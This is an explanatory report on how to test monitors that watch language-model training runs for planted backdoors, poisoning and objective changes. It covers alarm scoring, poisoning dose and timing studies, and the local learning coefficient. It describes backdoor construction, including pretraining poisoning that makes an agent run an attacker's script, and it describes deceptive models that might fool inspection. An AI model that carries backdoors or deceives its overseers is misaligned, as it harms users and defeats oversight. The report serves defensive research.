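# Testing training-run monitors on planted backdoors and objective changes

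## Why watch a training run, and how an alarm is scored

A training-run monitor is a tool for detecting dangerous changes in a machine-learning model during training. Nobody knows in advance whether or when such a change will happen in a real run, so researchers test monitors on changes they make themselves. They either plant a hidden behaviour or change what the training rewards at a chosen point, then check whether the monitor raises an alarm there. They also run the same monitor on ordinary training and count the false alarms.

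A neural network computes outputs from inputs using a large set of numbers called weights. Engineers set the weights in a training run, a long sequence of small adjustments. At each step, an algorithm draws a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number that is high when the model's predictions are far from the right answers) and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during the run. Anyone who has a checkpoint can later measure the model as it was at that step.

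Language models usually go through several stages of training. In pretraining, by far the longest, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller dataset, for instance to make the model follow instructions. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. It adds (α/r)·BA to a weight matrix W, where B and A are two thin matrices, r (the rank) is the narrow dimension they share, and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 16 adjusts 131,072.

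The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning affects the speed of the changes a monitor has to follow. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked a shift in the activations (the intermediate values a network computes on the way to its output) of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The shift built up over roughly 60 steps under LoRA but levelled off within 10 steps under full fine-tuning.

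A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger appears in its input. For one experiment in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), the experimenters fine-tuned models on instructions, some of which contained a made-up word and were paired with toxic answers. The poison rate, the share of training data that carries the planted behaviour, ranged from 1% to 50%. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the finished model shows the planted behaviour. An objective change is a switch, partway through training, to targets or rewards that favour different behaviour.

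### The case for watching the run

Developers already test finished models, but those tests can miss things, which is a reason to watch the training run too. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, points out that two models can reach the same loss with different internals, and that two models that behave identically on the training data can still diverge once people use them. The clearest example is a backdoored model, since a tester who does not know the trigger may see no difference between it and a clean one.

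Looking inside the finished model may not help either, if the model is capable enough. Hubinger (2022), in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, considers a model that plays along with its training because it understands the process well enough to manipulate it. Such a model might defeat inspection by simple means, for instance by seldom thinking about deception. Engineers who change the training until their tools find nothing cannot tell whether they have removed the problem or hidden it. Hubinger distinguishes inspecting a trained model from understanding when and why particular features emerge during training. People who favour watching the run hope to see deception form before the model is good at concealing it. Hubinger did not think this was close. He placed doing it reliably seventh in an ordered list of problems, and judged in 2022 that work on the third had hardly begun.

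The research programme called developmental interpretability turned this hope into a plan. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), its founders proposed to detect structural changes during training, trace them to a subset of the weights and, in the best case, intervene or abort the run. In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, a post from later that year, proponents wrote that "most of the risk is contained in sudden, undesired changes" to a model's values, capabilities or behaviour. Shallow Review's overview of the field, *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, adds that structures that form in a network "leave identifiable traces", which researchers can catch early. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) hopes, in its research agenda *Learning Theory*, to intervene "before harm is done and before money is spent".

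*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) shows that checking a model during fine-tuning can make it possible to stop before the model becomes misaligned. Researchers fine-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families on insecure code. Narrow harmful data like this can cause emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour well outside the subject of the data. The runs lasted 40 steps, with a checkpoint every five. On average, 93% of the task learning came before the misalignment. Seven combinations of model and random seed (the number that fixes chance elements of a run, such as data order) became misaligned. In five of them, stopping at an earlier checkpoint would have avoided the misalignment entirely while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. The researchers found those checkpoints by testing behaviour, so the result supports watching the run but does not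 yet support any internal signal. Internal signals become attractive where behavioural tests are too expensive to repeat at every checkpoint, or where nobody knows which input to try.

The argument as a whole needs three things to be true of dangerous changes, and all three are open to test.

*The change is sudden.* If it were slow and visible, repeated behavioural tests would give ample notice. Some changes are sudden. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, induction heads, which are components of a language model that, having seen the sequence A B earlier in a text, predict B when A appears again. In the pretraining runs where researchers first studied them, these heads formed within a narrow window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens (word pieces) of training text, and the model's ability to use earlier context jumped in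 the same window. But induction heads are harmless, and we can only guess whether deception or a changed goal would appear in the same way. The founders of developmental interpretability put "too infrequent" first on their list of ways the programme could fail, because perhaps only a few important structures form in transitions and nearly everything else develops gradually.

A monitor can give early warning of an abrupt change in behaviour only if something else measurable changes more gradually beforehand. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic, for example, memorise their training examples, appear stuck for a long time, and then abruptly begin to solve new problems, but the circuit responsible has been growing all along. The post *early warning signals for capabilities during training* uses a distinction from physics to explain when to expect such warning. Before some transitions,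 the loss landscape around the current weights flattens, and fluctuations grow as it does. In others, the system jumps from one stable state to another without these signs.

*The change affects the quantity being measured.* Overall loss is a poor measure because it averages over many skills that a model learns at different times, so it can fall smoothly while individual skills appear in jumps. The induction heads produced only a small bump in it. Barez and colleagues conclude that most transitions are too small to find this way and that a smooth loss curve is not evidence that none occurred. Most finer measures depend on a chosen set of probe inputs and miss any change that does not affect the model's response to those inputs.

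*The mark differs from the marks of harmless changes.* The founders worried that transitions might be "too frequent", happening almost constantly with no good way to sort them. Nghiem and colleagues tested this directly by using LoRA to fine-tune the same models on dangerous and on harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports, then measuring how far the activations moved. Harmless training moved them 72% as far as dangerous training did in a Llama model, and 65% as far in a Qwen model. Distance alone was therefore a weak guide, although the pattern of movement across seven directions did separate the two. Supporting this premise requires harmless runs for comparison, so an experiment that contains only altered runs can support only the first two premises.

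### What counts as a developmental detector

A developmental detector is a statistic computed at successive checkpoints and a rule for when to raise an alarm. The statistic might be the local learning coefficient (a measure of how quickly the volume of nearby low-loss weight settings shrinks as the loss tolerance is tightened), the slope of the loss curve, or how far the activations or weights have moved. The rule might be a fixed threshold or a jump of a certain size between neighbouring checkpoints. The rule matters because a person who looks at a curve after the fact can nearly always find a bend near the point where something happened.

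Barez and colleagues describe a procedure that would use such a detector. Engineers decide in advance what range of a quantity is acceptable and what they will do if it leaves that range. They then monitor the quantity at each checkpoint, intervene if it leaves the range, and test the model again afterwards. As of their November 2026 survey, no published system carried out the whole procedure at scale, though parts of it exist. In *PoTS* (2025), an auditor checks each update of the weights using only the checkpoint before it. The method caught backdoor training in most of the language models studied, in some cases when as little as 10% of the samples in a step were poisoned.

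Unlike a monitor that follows a training run, a scanner of finished models checks one set of final weights for a backdoor, usually by comparing them with models known to be clean. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes one such scanner, tested on fine-tuned SmolLM2, GPT-2 and Qwen models. Its alarm threshold is the highest score among a set of clean models. It flagged every backdoor in the study, but also two clean models, which scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold and differed from the others only in having a learning rate (the size of each training step) a quarter of the usual one. Both false alarms disappeared when the researchers rescaled each model's weight changes to the size typical of clean models before computing the score. A false alarm rate measured on one training recipe may not hold for another, and this also applies to detectors that follow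 a run.

Most work on transitions during training explains a transition already known to have happened. In Filan's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland describes developmental interpretability as studying whether the geometry around a model changes over training in step with the algorithm the model implements. To test this, researchers take a run in which they know what the model learned and when, and check whether the curve moves at the right place. Barez and colleagues find that nearly all evidence for early warning is retrospective in this way. The tests behind *early warning signals for capabilities during training* are also retrospective. The signal spiked before transitions in basically all the settings tried, but in almost every setting the experimenters already knew where a transition was. Runs chosen because they contain a transition can show how early a signal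 moves, but not how often it would move in a run without one.

### Scoring an alarm

The invented example below has seven short runs with a checkpoint every 100 steps. In runs A, B and C, the experimenters start mixing in backdoor data after step 150. Runs D to G are healthy, with no planted event and no known fault. The numbers are the detector's scores, and a score of 5 or more (in bold) raises an alarm. The third column gives the checkpoint at which the attack success rate first passes 50%, the reference measure here for when the backdoor is visible.

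| Run | Planted event | Visible from step | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 300 | 1 | **6** | **8** | **9** | **9** |
| B | yes | 300 | 2 | 2 | **7** | **8** | **8** |
| C | yes | 400 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| D | no | – | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| E | no | – | 2 | **6** | **7** | **6** | **5** |
| F | no | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| G | no | – | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

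The true positive rate is the share of dangerous cases that the detector flags. Counted by run, it is 2 out of 3, or 67%, because run C never reaches the threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, which is 1 run out of 4, or 25%. Run E might contain a benign transition, such as the model learning a harmless skill around step 200.

Lead time is the number of steps by which an alarm comes before the change is visible on the reference measure. It is 100 steps for A and 0 for B. C has no lead time and drops out of any average, so a mean lead time means little without the true positive rate. It also means little without the false alarm rate, because a useless detector that fires at the first checkpoint of every run would score a lead of at least 200 steps on all three planted events.

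AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each run's score is its highest value, A and B score higher than all four healthy runs, and C scores higher than all but E. The detector therefore ranks 11 of 12 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.92, even though it missed a third of the planted events. A threshold of 4 would also have caught C, though 100 steps late, with no further false alarms. But choosing that threshold after seeing the table fits it to these particular runs, and a fair score needs held-out seeds, which are runs that played no part in setting the threshold. A detector can rank cases well and still miss many of them at a fixed threshold.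 When Nghiem and colleagues applied monitors tuned on LoRA runs to full fine-tuning, the AUROC stayed at 0.92 to 0.93, but the unchanged threshold missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints.

The same table gives different rates if we count checkpoints instead of runs. Eight checkpoints come at or after the point where a backdoor is visible, and the detector flags six of them, or 75%. It also flags five of the other 27, or 19%, with four of those alarms in run E and one in run A. The run A alarm, at step 200, is a false alarm in this count but an early warning in the count by run. Suppose run E's four alarms had instead fallen one each in runs D, E, F and G. The false alarm rate per checkpoint would still be 19%, but the rate per run would rise from 25% to 100%, and an engineer who halts training at every alarm would have halted every healthy run.

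Counts per checkpoint and per run can differ because checkpoints from the same run are not independent. They share a seed, a dataset and most of their history, so if one looks odd, its neighbours tend to as well. Nghiem and colleagues tested their main monitor on 468 checkpoints from only 36 LoRA runs. It missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 of 251 safe ones, a false alarm rate of 2.0% per checkpoint. All five false alarms were on runs that later turned dangerous, so the false alarm rate per run was zero across the 12 runs that stayed safe. On the 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the behavioural change in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four. The mean lead was 0.4 steps and the median was 0.

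They computed their margins of error by resampling whole runs, which made the margins much wider. A variant of the monitor flagged 29 of the 251 safe checkpoints, or 11.6%, with a 95% interval from 3.2% to 21.7%. Treating the checkpoints as 251 independent trials would have given an interval of roughly 7.6% to 15.5%, less than half as wide. The main monitor raised no false alarms in 12 safe runs, but even if those runs were fully independent of one another, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 22% per run.

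## Planted events and what counts as ground truth

In the invented example above, the altered data entered after step 150 and the backdoor became visible at one later checkpoint. Real experiments are seldom this clear, because altered data can have no effect on the model, or an effect that no test detects until much later. Before scoring an alarm, experimenters have to say exactly what they planted and which moment they treat as the event.

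### Content, dose, start and duration

The content of a planted event is the behaviour the altered data teach and the conditions under which the model shows it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a backdoor as a rule that gives one output distribution for inputs with the trigger and a baseline distribution for all others. Trained models follow this rule only loosely. In a backdoored Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger produced the planted output about half the time. A log of what the experimenters planted is therefore an incomplete record of what the model learned.

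The usual measure of dose is the poison rate, but the absolute number of poisoned examples and the strength of the trigger can each matter more. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives the exact trade-off between poison rate and trigger size for a model with a single quadratic neuron. Let π be the poisoned fraction and α the trigger size, meaning how far the trigger shifts an input. For a given attack success rate, the required α grows as π^(−1/2) if the model's internal features stay fixed during training, but only as π^(−1/4) if the model learns its features. Cutting the poison to a hundredth therefore requires a trigger ten times larger in the first case and about 3.2 times larger in the second. Small networks trained on image datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 also needed smaller triggers when they learned features. In the theory, the poison changes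 accuracy on clean inputs only by a term of order π², so that accuracy is nearly useless as a warning at low doses.

Many poisoning studies scatter the altered examples evenly through training, so the event spans the whole run and no healthy stretch precedes it. Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, argues that runs whose recipes differ from step 0 contain no change point to find. A detector that separates them from healthy runs is distinguishing two groups of runs, which is easier than detecting a change within a run.

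Planted events in the literature are mostly of three kinds. One is *poisoned pretraining data*, which is typically a tiny amount spread over a long period, because the altered documents are mixed into an enormous amount of web text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a command-line agent (a model that does tasks by typing commands on a computer) to download and run an attacker's script. The most effective documents stated the behaviour as a fact in ordinary prose rather than demonstrating it, for instance in a software change note mentioning that a certain file path now triggers the command.

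*A backdoor added in fine-tuning* is usually denser and shorter, with a known start. The examples tend to show the behaviour directly, pairing an input that contains the trigger with the planted answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues made backdoored models this way, using full fine-tuning and several forms of LoRA.

An *objective change* needs no trigger and affects a whole class of inputs. For example, training might start to favour complying with harmful requests over refusing them. Changing the targets also changes the training text, but if the experimenters change only the reward, the prompts can stay identical. The model then learns from its own answers, so there may be no altered document to find.

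### Three dates

A planted event has three dates. The first is when the altered data or rewards enter the run. The second is when the model acquires the behaviour, meaning that its weights now support it. The third is when someone who does not know about the plant can detect the behaviour through ordinary evaluation. Whether an alarm counts as early or late can depend on which date is used.

Sometimes nobody can measure the second date directly. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give the example of a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. A model fresh from pretraining continues harmful text with more harmful text, with or without the trigger, so there is no difference to measure until later training has taught it to refuse. They therefore planted behaviours that are out of place at every stage: gibberish after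 the trigger, or a switch from English to German.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor was planted long before it showed up clearly in the test. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens, with poison only in the pretraining data. At the end of pretraining the attack success rate was still low, because the models had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. Clean fine-tuning taught them the format, and the rate then reached 92.0% in the 4-billion-weight model with a file path as trigger. Unpoisoned models given the same fine-tuning never produced the command, so fine-tuning alone cannot have created the behaviour. The association was already in the weights at the end of pretraining, when the test could not reveal it.

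The third date may never come, because a backdoor may not show up in tests run without the trigger. The poisoned models produced the command in 0.0% of samples on a held-out set of ordinary shell tasks, and in at most 0.06% on copies of the attack prompts with the trigger removed. At the largest size, they averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. Only someone who knows the trigger can measure the attack success rate, so a monitor that detects the backdoor before that rate rises may have a much larger lead over the tests available to a real developer. After an objective change the gap is usually smaller, since anyone who asks the right kind of question can see the new behaviour.

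The recorded date of a planted event also depends on how the event is measured. Hu and colleagues draw 32 answers to each prompt and count a success if any one contains the command. If each answer has a 2% chance of containing it, a prompt counts as a success 48% of the time, so this measure registers a backdoor well before a single-answer test would. In his fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-0.6B, Wang switched the data to mathematics problems and raised the learning rate. Loss on the original kind of text crossed a sensitive threshold 10 steps later, but took 190 to 220 steps to cross a threshold for serious damage. An alarm 60 steps after the switch would be 50 steps late by the first threshold and at least 130 steps early by the second.

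### Dose and timing in pretraining

Souly and colleagues' main experiment tested whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on about 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in each run. Three seeds per configuration gave 72 models. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They compared each model's continuations with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably garbled output.

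The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size ended with an increase above 200. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model.

The models also acquired the backdoors at similar relative points in their runs, which Souly and colleagues interpret as a sign that a model needs to see a certain number of poisoned documents. For a monitor, this means the acquisition date depends on how quickly those documents arrive. On their account, a model given 500 poisoned documents should acquire the backdoor in roughly half as many steps as one given 250 in a run of the same length.

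Another set of experiments, which used less compute, tested whether it matters when poisoning starts. The researchers took checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000-step pretraining and trained each one on ten batches containing only German-switching examples. At the same low learning rate, all three had a high attack success rate after four batches. The amount of clean text the model had already seen made no visible difference. Four batches contain 4,096 training sequences, far more than 250, so the "near-constant number" applies only to one training recipe at a time. In related runs, putting more poisoned examples in each batch raised the total number needed. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and a dense batch supplies many examples but only one update.

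Timing mattered more in fine-tuning. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 20 poisoned examples placed at the beginning of fine-tuning left a backdoor, but 20 placed at the end, after clean examples, did not. A hundred at the end worked well at a constant learning rate but not when the rate declined towards zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of examples needed for 80% attack success from 90 to 20. Two runs with the same poison rate can therefore differ in whether the model learns the planted backdoor.

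A planted backdoor can also fade with further training. Continued clean pretraining slowly lowered the success of the German-switching backdoor, and a short course of fine-tuning that taught Pythia to answer German questions in English brought it almost to zero. A year later, Hu and colleagues found that their backdoors persisted much better. Their file-path backdoor in the 4-billion-weight model stood at 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. One likely reason is that their clean training never contradicted the planted rule, as the fine-tuning on German questions did.

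Hu and colleagues' results also limit how far the figure of 250 documents generalises. At a poison rate of 0.1%, final attack success with the file-path trigger was 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, it was 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. All three models were trained on the same amount of poison, so size itself made a large difference. When the rate was lowered to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the rare-string backdoor worked on 1.4% of prompts in the largest model. This is a far weaker result than the gibberish backdoor achieved with a tenth as many documents.

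Plants of this size need not disturb the run as a whole. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, put ten experiments into a single pretraining run, including replications of two earlier backdoors. The experiments altered 1.8% of the 210 billion tokens used to train their main model, which had 1.5 billion weights. The backdoors worked, and the experiments had minimal effect on overall training dynamics and performance. Monitors that rely on coarse signals such as total loss may therefore miss such plants. Packing many plants into one run is a poor way to test a monitor, because nobody could tell which plant had set off an alarm.

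### Scoring alarms in the hard cases

A model sometimes never learns a plant, as with the 100 documents that failed to produce gibberish. An alarm on such a run is correct if the monitor is meant to detect tampering with the data, but false if it is meant to detect a dangerous change in the model. Most of the monitors in this report are meant to detect dangerous changes, so it is fair to treat these runs as harmless but list them separately from healthy runs, since something unusual did happen to them. Nghiem and colleagues also labelled checkpoints by measured behaviour. They counted their runs on a number-sequence dataset as safe because it did not cause the misalignment it was meant to cause.

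Whether a planted behaviour counts as "never learned" depends on a threshold. Under the 50% rule in the invented example, the rare-string backdoor at 10.5% would count as never learned, even though an attacker who gets thousands of attempts could still exploit it. The threshold should reflect how much harm the behaviour could do at that rate, and the experimenters should set it before they look at the monitor's output.

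A plant whose effects appear long after insertion is harder to score. If a monitor had raised an alarm during Hu and colleagues' pretraining, the alarm would count as an early warning, provided that a comparable unpoisoned run did not trigger one. An alarm during the clean fine-tuning, just as attack success rose, might instead be a response to the model learning the chat format, a benign change that happens at that point in every model, poisoned or not. That alarm counts only if an unpoisoned model does not trigger one in the same stage.

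An early alarm during pretraining also needs to be checked against runs where no backdoor forms. Suppose a run contains 250 planted documents scattered through the data, and the monitor fires after the first 50, before the model has acquired the backdoor. If it also fires after 50 documents in runs that receive only 100, where no backdoor ever forms, then it is responding to the presence of odd text and can't predict whether a backdoor will form.

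A gradual change in the data mix has no single start. If experimenters raise the share of altered data from 0% to 10% over 10,000 steps, the model's response may still be abrupt. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that the amount of knowledge a model takes in can change sharply as the mixing ratio varies, and that the threshold frequency depends on model size. Dating the event to the first altered example would count an alarm at a share of 0.1% as correct, though that share might never have taught the model anything. Dating it to the end of the ramp would count alarms as correct even if they came after the behaviour was obvious. A better method is to branch off extra runs that hold the share constant at several levels, and find out which levels eventually produce the behaviour. An alarm on the ramp is then correct if it comes after the share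 has passed the lowest such level, and its lead time runs from the alarm to the measured appearance of the behaviour.

### Controls for a valid test

In a *shared-prefix fork*, healthy and altered runs branch from one checkpoint. Wang trained three seeds for 300 healthy steps each, saved the weights and the internal state of the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), and continued each seed in four branches of 600 steps, one of them healthy. Branches of the same seed share their starting weights and early data, so experimenters cannot mistake differences in these for the effect of the plant. But the branches are not independent evidence, because they also share whatever is peculiar to their checkpoint. A test therefore needs several prefixes with different seeds, some of them held out so that experimenters do not set and test the threshold on the same runs.

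A healthy branch that continues on the old data is still too easy a comparison, because the altered branch differs from it in topic, format and novelty as well as in danger, and a detector might respond to any of these. The remedy is to compare the altered branch with one given a *harmless change matched to the plant* in size and format. For an objective change, the match can be nearly exact. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* pairs runs that have identical prompts, order and seed and differ only in whether the target answer complies or refuses, and Nghiem and colleagues' extreme-sports runs follow a similar plan. Backdoors are harder to match. For the gibberish plant, one could keep the trigger and follow it with normal text, which controls for the odd string but not for the random tokens. Or one could keep the random tokens and drop the trigger, which risks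 teaching the model to produce gibberish at any time. Using both controls would show which ingredient the detector responds to. Without such controls, a detector that recognises only unfamiliar data could be mistaken for one that recognises danger. This weakness is common in the neighbouring field of backdoor defence, where Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers and found that they reported too little about how defences behave under benign conditions.

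A *ladder of doses* repeats the test from a dose too small to have any effect up to a very large one, because a detector that catches a plant at a 50% poison rate may miss one at 0.001%. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace* used 19 steps from 0% to 100% harmful data, with ten runs at each step for each of four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. A separate experiment varied the size of the dataset to distinguish the effect of the share of harmful examples from that of their number. The share alone explained 92% to 97% of the variation in a score computed from the weights, and the number alone explained 61% to 76%. Souly and colleagues measured behaviour instead, and found that attack success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. The two experiments differ a great deal, since the fine-tuning sets had at most 200 examples and no trigger. But if both patterns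 held in pretraining, a large clean corpus would dilute the signal in the weights while leaving the backdoor intact, and a ladder that raises the share and the number together would not reveal this.

Each step of the ladder also needs several seeds. Hu and colleagues used one seed for their low-dose runs, and the backdoor was stronger at a dose of 0.0005% (1.4%) than at 0.01% (0.8%), which they attributed to noise. Even at 0.1%, the one seed in this comparison gave 20.0%, while the average over three seeds was 10.5%.

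Very high doses cause a different error. When Wang tested learning rates for deliberately damaging a model, 25 times the normal rate ruined it within 25 steps. No detector could have given useful warning, so a lead time of zero would not have measured the detector's quality. He settled on 15 times the normal rate, which damaged the model slowly enough to follow.

Finally, the experimenters need *an independent check that the plant changed the model*, and this check must not use the monitor's own signal. Without it, they may record a miss when the model had learned nothing, or a success when an alarm merely followed the insertion of data. Wang set his conditions in advance, using loss alone. For the switch to mathematics problems, the final loss had to be at least 0.30 above that of the healthy branch from the same seed, and the first crossing had to come at least 50 steps after the fork.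 He did not count an earlier, milder data change as damage, which had raised the loss by only 0.06.

Souly and colleagues' three measures are a good minimum for a backdoor: how often the trigger works, how often the model behaves normally without it, and how often it behaves normally when given a similar but different string. The third can change after the backdoor is planted. Immediately after poisoning, similar strings also made Pythia produce some German, but a little more clean training largely stopped this. Experimenters should therefore run this check at every checkpoint, not just the last. If pretraining checkpoints cannot yet show the behaviour, experimenters could copy each one, give the copy the same clean fine-tuning that the final model will receive, and test the copy. This would take a lot of compute, but it would show when the model acquired a backdoor like Hu and colleagues',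 which direct tests of the pretraining checkpoints largely miss.

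## The local learning coefficient as a detector

The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many weight settings give the same outputs. Developmental interpretability relies heavily on the LLC. According to Barez and colleagues, the programme's central empirical result is that bends in the LLC curve match known events in the training of transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

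### What the LLC measures

For a checkpoint whose weights sit at a minimum of the loss, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε above that minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, apart from a constant and sometimes a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC).

Suppose a model has a single weight w and loss w². The loss stays below ε while w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and the LLC is 1/4. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the interval for w² shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, while the one for w⁴ shrinks only from 0.63 to 0.2. A weight with no effect on the loss contributes nothing to the LLC.

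If the loss of a model with d weights rises quadratically in every direction, the LLC is d/2, and any redundancy lowers it. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a loss (u + v)² with two weights. Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the loss, so the low-loss region is a strip and the LLC is 1/2 instead of 1. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of weight directions that the data constrain, with directions in which the loss rises more slowly than quadratically counting for less. A higher LLC means a more tightly constrained and, in this sense, more complex model. Ordinary curvature measures use only second derivatives at the minimum, so they cannot distinguish a direction in which the loss rises as w⁴ from one in which it stays flat.

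Bayesian theory gives a reason to expect the LLC to change when a model learns something. Bayesian learning spreads probability over all weight settings, and with n training examples it favours the region with the lowest value of nL + λ log n, where L is the loss in that region and λ is its LLC. If a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one and an LLC 5 higher, Bayesian learning favours the simple solution up to about 4,200 examples and the complex one beyond that. At the switch, the loss falls and the LLC rises. Real networks learn by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the weights, and it is an open question how far the Bayesian result applies to them.

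The same formula suggests why a small number of poisoned documents might be enough to plant a backdoor. Suppose that learning the backdoor lowers the loss on each poisoned example by Δ and raises the LLC by δλ. With k poisoned examples among n, the formula favors the backdoor once kΔ exceeds δλ log n, so the required k grows only with the logarithm of the dataset size. Between the smallest and largest models that Souly and colleagues trained, the data grew from about 12 billion to 260 billion tokens, which raises log n by only 13%. That is consistent with their finding that the number of poisoned documents needed was nearly constant, though the argument assumes that δλ and Δ do not depend on model size. If the argument is right, a backdoor should raise the LLC, at least when measured on data that include the trigger.

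### Estimating the LLC from a checkpoint

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space with millions of dimensions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) introduced the estimator that most later work uses. It draws samples of weight settings w around the checkpoint w* and computes

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w*).

The probability of drawing weights w is proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where w* denotes the checkpoint's weights. The setting nβ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss, and γ, the localisation strength, controls how strongly it pulls samples towards w*. In practice, the samples are drawn with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which starts at w* and at each step moves the weights slightly down the loss gradient, pulls them towards w* and adds random noise. If the loss is flat in many directions, the noise raises the loss only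 slightly, so the average loss and the estimate stay low.

The formula works on the one-weight examples. For the loss w² with no localisation, the samples follow a bell curve and w² averages 1/(2nβ), so multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. For w⁴ the average is 1/(4nβ), which gives 1/4. The exact LLCs of deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, are known from theory, and experimenters have used them to check the estimator on larger models.

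With localisation switched on, the estimate for w² becomes nβ/(2nβ + γ). *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) uses nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, which would give 0.50. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) also uses nβ = 30, but with γ = 200, which would give 0.12. Researchers fit the settings to their own models, so neither choice is a mistake, but LLC estimates made with different settings are not comparable. A detector therefore needs a single set of settings, fixed before the run starts.

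That is awkward, because researchers usually tune the settings on checkpoints they already have. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure*, they tried a grid of step sizes and values of nβ on a few runs, and looked for a range where the estimate did not depend on the step size. Settings that suit one checkpoint may not suit the next. In the deep linear networks of *The Local Learning Coefficient*, the geometry varied so much between and within models that no single step size suited them all. Some chains in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) became unstable and gave no usable estimate. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), if nβ is too small, the samples can cross into the basin of another minimum, and the estimate is then no longer local. A sudden jump in an LLC curve can therefore come from the sampler as well as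 from the model.

The compute required also limits how often anyone can estimate the LLC. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads* uses 800 sampling steps per checkpoint (four chains of 200), while *Dynamics of Transient Structure* uses 32,000 (eight chains of 4,000, with the first 2,500 of each discarded). With the 32,000-step settings, estimating the LLC for all the checkpoints of one very small training run took about one hour on a TPU, a specialised AI chip. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) proposes a related measure that looks for signs of unused directions in the activations at a single checkpoint. On the models tested there, it takes orders of magnitude less compute than a calibrated LLC estimate, but it measures a different aspect of the geometry.

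Ji and colleagues found a more basic problem in Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion weights. With standard localisation, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the neighbourhood of the checkpoint. When they made localisation strong enough to preserve the predictions, the samples depended almost entirely on the localisation term. They had to restrict the samples to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same, and compute most of the estimate from curvature. LLC curves computed with the standard sampler on models of this size may therefore measure something other than the LLC. That quantity could still work as an alarm, but the theory would no longer explain why.

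### Stages of training in two small transformers

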